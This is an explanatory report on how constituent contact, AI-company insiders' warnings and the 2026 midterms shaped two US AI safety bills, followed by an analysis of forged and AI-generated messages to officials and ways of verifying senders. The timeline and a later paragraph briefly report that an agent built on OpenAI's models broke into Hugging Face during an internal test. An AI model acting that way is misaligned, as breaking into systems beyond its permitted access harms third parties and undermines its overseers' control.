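The subject reached a much larger audience on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had quit Anthropic. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the decade ends. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that Coxon had been at the company for four months and gave up his equity to speak out. Two Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed that AI could cause human extinction. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down. Within hours, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed.

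Members of the public began to organize within two days. On September 10, a Resistbot user named Mariah started the petition *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, which cites Coxon's post and an open letter in which nearly 1,400 AI employees urged the government to "pace the frontier of automated AI development". Another Resistbot petition, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, dates from the same day. Two more, *Push for congressional regulation of AI* and *No More Blank Checks for AI*, followed over the next seven weeks.

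| Petition | Started | Signers |
|---|---|---|
| Enact AI Regulations Now!! | September 10 | 233 by September 16; 1,577 by September 29 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence | September 10 | 645 by September 18 |
| Push for congressional regulation | September 30 | 135 by October 4 |
| No More Blank Checks for AI | October 26 | 86 by October 26 |

These counts are snapshots from different dates, and some petitions will have grown since. The four add up to 2,443 signatures, some of them probably from the same people. Resistbot delivers each one as a letter, so unlike the Statement these signatures do become contacts. If every signer of the three petitions addressed to Congress reached two senators and a representative, and signers of the one addressed to the Senate reached two senators, the total would be

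(1,577 + 135 + 86) × 3 + 645 × 2 = 6,684

or about 12 for each member of Congress. That is fewer than the 9,000 contacts that Mike Davis counted in a single day in July 2025. The *Enact AI Regulations Now!!* petition puts the views of Coxon's post at over 70 million, which is about 44,000 views for each person who signed. Views are not people, and many of those people live abroad or contacted Congress in other ways, but very few of those who saw the warning can have acted on it through Resistbot.

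5 Calls added scripts too. By the second half of September, two of the 12 issues featured at the top of its site were about AI. One campaign supported the AI Kill Switch Act. The other used the broader script with six requests, two of which named that bill and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. 5 Calls gave no count of calls for either campaign. The petition of September 30 copies all six requests nearly word for word, including the misspelling "reign in", so an office that got both the calls and the letters would have received one organization's text through two services.

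Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that also campaigns against data centers, offered a form message to Congress supporting the ban. The message, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the bill as "to be introduced soon", so the group was collecting messages before there was a bill to cosponsor. The page doesn't show how many messages were sent.

No congressional office appears to have said publicly how many calls or letters it received about AI in September 2026, and no figure like the Senate's call rate of February 2025 has surfaced for that month. Offices may have received many calls without saying so, but people outside them can't tell.

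### What the two bills would do

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow them or shut them down, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system if the computing to train it cost over $100 million and, where its operator offers it to others, it earned that operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

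The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled it on September 23. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. This is a lower bar than the Statement's, which describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans. By late 2026 a court could plausibly decide that some AI systems already on sale met the bill's definition. The bill also has no clause lifting the ban once scientists and the public are satisfied.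 Someone like Russell, who signed the Statement as a demand for safety measures, could consistently oppose the bill, so campaigners can't assume that the Statement's signers support it.

### Contact, insiders or the election

The order of events rules out some explanations.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that an agent built on its models broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI software |
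| July 23 | Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| September 3 | Sanders announces that he will propose a ban on superintelligence |
| September 8 | Coxon publishes his resignation |
| September 10 | Users start the first two Resistbot petitions |
| September 11 | Dozens of members of Congress have called for urgent action |
| September 23 | Sanders and Casar unveil the ban bill |
| November 3 | Midterm elections |

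Neither bill began with Coxon or with the calls and petitions that followed his post. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported the Sanders plan five days before Coxon resigned. In *AI #185*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz said opinion was already shifting by then and that Coxon greatly intensified the shift.

The break-in at Hugging Face is a better candidate for what prompted the Kill Switch Act. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) linked the two, and *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) tied the wider run of proposals to such incidents. But two days is very little time to write a bill, and this one fits the incident badly. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that companies offer to others, whereas the break-in started during an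 internal test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Lieu had probably been working on the bill already and chose a favorable week to introduce it. He also did not need callers to tell him about the danger, because he had signed a public statement on extinction risk years earlier, when lgonza could find no other sitting legislator in the world who had done so.

There is stronger evidence that constituents influenced the ban bill. By June, ControlAI's users had sent up to 195,000 messages asking officials to support a law prohibiting superintelligence, and in September two members proposed one. Because the request is so unusual, this match is better evidence of influence than a match on data centers or job training. But few of the messages can have gone to Sanders. Vermont has about 0.2 percent of the country's people. If its residents sent that share of the roughly 185,000 American messages,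 split evenly among the state's three members of Congress, his office got about 120. Sanders was also renewing an earlier demand for a pause on advanced AI when he announced the ban, so supporting one was a smaller change of position for him than for most members.

When the bill came out, its sponsors promoted it with endorsements from AI company employees. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes supporting statements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, but includes no tally of constituents. The sponsors evidently thought that a few such endorsements would impress their colleagues more than a large number of letters.

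Insiders' warnings also best explain the rush of statements from members of Congress on September 9 to 11. Solender found that dozens of members, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action within three days of Coxon's post, and attributed the surge to warnings from Coxon and his former colleagues. On September 16, Resistbot's page still showed only 233 signers for its most popular petition. Constituents may have been quicker to call than to sign petitions, and members may have heard from worried constituents without mentioning it. But callers and legislators were reacting to the same post, so even a large number of calls that week would be weak evidence that the calls influenced any legislator.

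The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits the post, which had passed 100 million views by then, with bringing three senators from opposite sides of the AI debate together on one piece of legislation. The timing suggests the post had some influence, but the break-ins also gave the senators a reason to negotiate.

The coming election explains members' rhetoric better than it explains the two bills. Sanders was not up for reelection, having won a new six-year term in 2024, and Lieu was still pressing for a vote after the election. For other Democrats, AI was a convenient issue on which to attack the Republican majority, and any who expected to be in the majority in January had little to gain by passing a bill in September and sharing the credit. Representative Joe Morelle of New York said Republicans should be ashamed of having done nothing,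 and called AI a top priority for the next Congress.

On the available evidence, citizen contact was the weakest of the three influences. If it worked, it probably did so slowly, by introducing offices to the subject of superintelligence before the insiders spoke, though no published record would show this.

### Why the House did not vote

Speaker Mike Johnson, who decides which bills reach the House floor, did not want an AI safety bill there before the election. He told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate AI in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China", according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). President Trump agreed, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A Republican who supported such a bill would have been defying the party's leaders weeks before an election, and Trump could have vetoed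 it anyway.

The House also had only four working days left before members went home to campaign. Solender (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on a letter by Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, that asked Johnson to keep the House in session until it advanced AI safeguards. Two other Democrats had signed it by that Friday afternoon. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, separately called for a special session. House members can force a vote over the speaker's objection if 218 of them sign a discharge petition, but only after a committee has had the bill for 30 legislative days, so they could not use one until after the election.

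Johnson did schedule one vote connected to AI that week, on a bill to stop data centers from raising people's electricity costs. 5 Calls complained that the bill only asked state regulators to consider making data centers pay their own grid costs. His choice suggests that the AI worries House leaders were paying attention to were those about household costs, and that callers who asked for a ban on superintelligence were competing with those worries.

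Democrats also made differing demands. Sanders wanted a ban and a pause, while others preferred safety reviews or mandatory reporting. Moran, the Republican sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and called for deliberate policymaking. Some members disliked a proposed select committee on AI because it might take jurisdiction from their own committees. 5 Calls offered the ban, the kill switch and the new committee as options in one script, so its calls could not have settled these disagreements.

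Some politicians distrusted the warnings. A senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. On the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, called the reaction "mass panic", argued that existing laws were sufficient, and suspected that AI companies had financial reasons to want a slowdown. Senator Bernie Moreno, the Ohio Republican whose office had blamed "dark money" for the calls of February 2025, wrote to Amodei that his comments were "panic-inducing" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*). Constituents who repeated the insiders' estimates of extinction risk would have met the same doubts, with less authority to answer them.

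The election changed who will control the House but did not advance either bill in 2026. House Democrats elected Lieu as chair of their caucus on November 18, and he wanted the Kill Switch Act passed in the weeks before the new Congress. Broadband Breakfast reported that it was still in the Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. The ban bill had been numbered H.R. 10538 in the House and S. 5493 in the Senate by late October, but it does not appear to have received a vote. Both bills will expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

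## Machine-written, false and paid-for messages

A legislator who gets 200 emails against an AI bill learns something from them only if people who care about the bill are likelier to write than people who don't. Writing a letter used to take long enough to make that a safe assumption. Suppose that 5 percent of the residents who care strongly would spend half an hour on a letter, but only 0.1 percent of those who barely care. Each letter then multiplies the odds that its sender cares strongly by

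5 ÷ 0.1 = 50

If a website drafts the letter and sends it with one click, perhaps 20 percent of the first group and 4 percent of the second would use it, and the factor drops to 5. If a company sends letters in the names of people it never asked, the factor is 1, so the letters are no evidence about those people. The percentages are illustrative, but language models tend to lower the factor because they make a unique letter almost as easy to produce as a form message. California State Senator Christopher Cabaldon, quoted in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, said that governments rely on "some friction, some effort" to learn what matters to the public.

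A machine-written message can be genuine if a real person has agreed to send it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) describes Objector, a British service that scans planning applications and drafts objections for residents who want to oppose them. The committee also notes that AI can help people with disabilities take part. A letter sent in someone's name without their agreement is forged, even if a human wrote it.

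### False comments on net neutrality

The best-documented fraud of this kind took place in 2017 and did not require AI. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was taking comments on repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York Attorney General Letitia James concluded in May 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

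Broadband for America, a group funded by the broadband industry, paid $4.2 million for a repeal campaign that produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about 49 cents each. A college student who wanted to keep the rules submitted another 7.7 million under invented names, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). Counting comments would therefore have misled the FCC about support on both sides.

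The industry campaign hired six lead generators, firms that collect and sell consumers' details, to offer rewards such as gift cards and ask people to join the campaign. Nearly all of them made up the responses instead, Insurance Journal (2023) reported. One advertising firm, LCX, claimed to have recruited 1.5 million people. According to BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign”*, the firm had copied about 1.4 million names from records stolen in a data breach, and most of the rest from a list it had supplied for an earlier FCC proceeding. Another comment carried the name of a man who had died seven years earlier.

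Broadband for America wanted to give FCC chairman Ajit Pai "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal, according to the attorney general's report, as quoted by Law & Crime. The comments were meant to let him cite a large number of supporters. They probably did not change his mind, since he already favored repeal.

The campaign also sent more than half a million fake letters to Congress. Spread evenly, that is

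500,000 ÷ 535 ≈ 935 letters per member

or most of a week's mail for a House office in 2013. An office that checked only names and addresses would have had no reason to reject them. In other campaigns, lead generators produced more than 3.5 million false signatures on letters and petitions to legislators and other officials.

Cornell University political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner argue in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that poor technology exposed the manipulation. Only 6 percent of the comments were unique, and seven texts made up 38 percent of the total. Farrell and Schneier likewise wrote in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators caught the fraud because it was crude.

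Repeated wording, however, shows only that people used a template, which honest campaigns also do. To prove fraud, the New York attorney general's staff obtained tens of thousands of internal emails, planning documents, bank records and invoices, along with hundreds of millions of data records, according to the office's report *Fake Comments*. A language model could have worded each of LCX's comments differently, but the names would still have matched the stolen records.

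Six firms agreed to pay just over $5 million in two rounds of settlements. The campaign's organizers had ignored warning signs, but James found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm knew directly about the fraud, and so did not find that they had broken New York law. A sponsor that hires through several layers of contractors can therefore benefit from forged messages at little legal risk.

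### Letters written by GPT-3

In 2020 Kreps and Kriner tested whether legislators' offices respond differently to machine-written letters. Students wrote left- and right-leaning letters on six issues, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's most advanced language model, wrote similar ones. The researchers emailed 32,398 letters to about 7,200 state legislators, sending each four or five, and compared how often the offices replied to each kind.

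| Issue | Reply rate for GPT-3's letters compared with students' letters |
|---|---|
| Gun control, health policy | Virtually the same |
| Education | Higher, but chance could explain it |
| Policing, reproductive rights, taxes | Up to about 4 percentage points lower |
| All six issues | About 2 points lower |

With roughly 16,000 letters of each kind, the standard error of the overall difference is at most about half a point, so the 2-point gap is probably real. Each issue had only about 2,700 letters of each kind, so the data can't rule out a gap of 2 or 3 points for gun control and health policy.

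A reply shows that an office thought a letter worth answering, but not that anyone logged the opinion, passed it to the legislator or gave it any weight. The students wrote their letters for the experiment, not as constituents, so Kreps and Kriner were comparing two kinds of false letter. Offices answered both at nearly the same rate. AI made false letters much easier to produce without making each one more convincing.

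Some legislators noticed mistakes in the GPT-3 letters. One letter came from "Rebecca Johnson", who claimed to be a single father. Models in use by 2026 write far better than GPT-3, so offices can't count on errors like that to spot machine-written letters.

For *DOCKET* (2026), Spangher, Peale and colleagues collected 42.3 million comments submitted to 44 federal agencies over ten years and asked language models how proposed rules should change. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' feedback matched points that commenters had made. The models criticized proposals in general terms and gave fewer citations, specific details and personal experiences than people did.

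Most of the models also aligned most closely with government positions and least with those of labor unions. A union member who lets a model choose the arguments may therefore send a comment closer to the agency's view than to the union's, even after approving every word. But Spangher and colleagues did not test whether officials could identify machine-written comments, and a campaign could easily give a model the personal details it lacks.

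### The campaigns against clean-air rules

In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for over 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. The agency had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most of its agenda items draw fewer than ten comments. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, traced the emails to CiviClick, which advertises itself as an AI-powered advocacy platform. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant and partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent of Southern California Gas, had hired CiviClick. He did not answer when the newspaper asked who had paid.

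It is unclear whether AI wrote any of the emails. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, denied using AI in this campaign, though the company offers clients AI tools for personalizing messages. The air district reached no firm conclusion. Cabaldon nevertheless referred to "at least 20,000 public comments generated by AI" when arguing for a bill against the practice.

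There is better evidence that some of the emails were forged. District staff contacted 172 people whose names appeared on comments. Five answered; two confirmed that they had written, and three said they knew nothing about it. A coalition of local governments later told the legislature that "many" people had disowned their messages. With only five answers, a 95 percent confidence interval for the share of forgeries runs from about 15 to 95 percent, and the 167 people who did not reply may differ from those who did. Staff also found several messages sent from one CiviClick address under different names, and an email thanking the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that the agency had written.

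Even if every email was genuine, the total was a poor guide to local opinion. Clevinger said CiviClick had approached more than half a million people from its database. If each of the 20,000 emails came from a different person, about 4 percent of the people approached sent one.

Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote. Klink also said so, in a sponsored article promoting CiviClick. But by Klink's count, almost 40 local governments and about 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules, and a Trump-appointed U.S. attorney had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. One switched vote would have produced a 6–6 tie, so the emails changed the outcome only if they swayed at least two members.

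A similar dispute arose around San Francisco, where the regional air district plans to phase out gas water heaters. The Bay Area Council, a business group, paid a company called Speak4 to run a campaign against the rule. According to Sierra Club (2026), which supports the rule, a watchdog group obtained 85 of the campaign's emails through a public records request, and the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten (about 12 percent) were sent without the named person's consent. Nobody has established whether the people named in the other emails consented.

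Green (2026) reported in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that Chevron donated about $150,000 to the council in the second quarter of 2026. The 85 emails were already public in March, before the donation. The council did not say how it used the money.

In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named as senders had not sent them. CiviClick had also worked on that campaign. SEJ's *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026) reported that officials in several parts of the country were receiving large numbers of seemingly fake messages against renewable energy. These cases all concern energy, but anyone could use the same services to contact a legislator about an AI bill.

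### Paid campaigns on AI bills

Payment alone does not make contact false. In Bergan and Cole's Michigan experiment, a consulting firm recruited the callers, but they were real constituents who agreed to speak to their legislators. A paid campaign is astroturfing when its organizers try to make it look spontaneous. An official can judge a campaign by asking who paid for it, whether each named person agreed and whether those people live in the district.

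Industry-funded groups that supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws are hard to assess on all three points. People who called their senators after seeing American Edge's advertisements chose to call, but may not have known that Meta had funded the group. The American Innovators Network spoke openly about its targeted messages, but nobody can judge whether the people who responded were willing constituents without figures for how many there were or where they lived.

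Safety groups also pay staff to generate contact, and not all of it comes from constituents. ControlAI's website has people write to their own representatives, and the group reports the number of senders as well as messages. Americans for Responsible Innovation went further in 2026 and reported how many petition signers lived in three House districts. The volunteers in the November 2025 calling sessions against preemption were real and willing, but most were not constituents of the members they called.

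Nearly all these totals come only from the organizers, so outsiders have to take their word that the people named consented. The risk of fabrication is greatest when a contractor has promised a certain number of messages. LCX and other lead generators fabricated responses in real people's names to meet their targets, and Klink recalled that CiviClick had guaranteed its results. An industry group or a safety group that bought messages on those terms would give its contractor the same reason to cheat.

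### Checking who sent a message

Congressional offices usually check addresses, which filters out people from other districts but does not stop forgers, who can use real names and addresses. Two specialists recommended ZIP codes to Planning Magazine as an unobtrusive check, but a ZIP code is even easier to supply.

Asking the named person works better, and an office needs to ask only a sample. If 30 randomly chosen senders replied and all confirmed their messages, the office could be 95 percent confident that forgeries made up less than about 10 percent of the batch. But at the South Coast district's response rate of 3 percent, getting 30 replies would take roughly 1,000 inquiries, and the people who reply may differ from those who don't.

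Phone verification checks people when they send a message, for example by making them enter a code from a text message. A forger would then need access to a separate phone number for every invented supporter. However, the code does not show where someone lives, and some people would rather not give the government their number. The South Coast district is considering a secure portal and human verification for all comments.

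Software can also group near-identical messages. Spangher and colleagues clustered comments with similar wording and then analyzed representative comments from each cluster. Without that step, comments to the FCC would have dominated the data, because they made up 30.6 million of the 42.3 million comments, or 72 percent.

Senders can evade this method by having a language model reword every message. Spangher and colleagues also extracted the separate claims in each comment, and grouping comments by claim is harder to evade. Grouping by claim helps an agency that wants to know what the arguments are, but it is less useful to a legislator who wants to know how many constituents care.

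Detecting AI text is a poor substitute for checking consent. Kreps and Kriner cite detectors that are close to 90 percent accurate. If 1,000 of 10,000 emails were machine-written and a detector classified 90 percent of each kind correctly, it would flag 900 machine-written emails and 900 written by people. Many senders of the machine-written emails might have asked a chatbot to help them express a view they really hold.

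California's new law, SB 1159, bans knowingly using AI to falsely represent that a person contacted a government agency, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026). It tries to protect people who use AI for their own messages by allowing this use, provided that they send no more than an ordinary participant plausibly would. LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) records that Governor Newsom signed the law on September 30, 2026, after final votes of 74–0 in the Assembly and 37–0 in the Senate.

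The ban covers only frauds that use AI. It would not cover a firm that copied names from a stolen list and attached a form letter, as LCX did. Nor would it cover the forged CiviClick emails if Clevinger's denial is true. Other fraud laws might apply in both cases. SB 1159 also lets agencies use the detection tools that large AI developers must provide under an earlier law. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes that law as requiring tools that recognize AI-made audio, images and video, so an agency could hardly use them on an email.

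Two civil liberties groups opposed SB 1159. Oakland Privacy pointed out that real advocates also send thousands of bulk emails, and that officials would probably have to invade people's privacy to tell those emails from forgeries. California's open meetings law for local bodies lets people comment under an alias, which address checks would rule out. The First Amendment Coalition feared that an agency could declare a real person to be an AI and ignore the message. The committee then added the protection for people's own use of AI, but the law still does not specify how an agency should decide who is real.

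The same objection applies to any strict filter. A rule that discarded near-identical messages would remove most letters from people who use templates because they lack the time or confidence to write their own. Staff in the congressional surveys said even form messages have some influence, which those people would lose. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, which wants an investigation of the forged comments, told Planning Magazine that more safeguards would discourage real people from taking part.

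Kreps and Kriner suggest that legislators rely more on district polls and town meetings. A good poll reaches people who would never write, and nobody can distort it by sending more emails. Meetings are harder to fake than letters, but they favor people with free evenings. Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant, told the magazine that online comments had opened the process to caregivers, shift workers and people with disabilities. Those groups would lose influence if officials began to discount emailed messages.

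Officials could keep template messages but count only one per confirmed constituent and record the arguments separately. A parent who sends a ready-made letter about chatbots would still count as one person, while a firm that delivers 20,000 emails would get credit only for the senders who confirm that they agreed.
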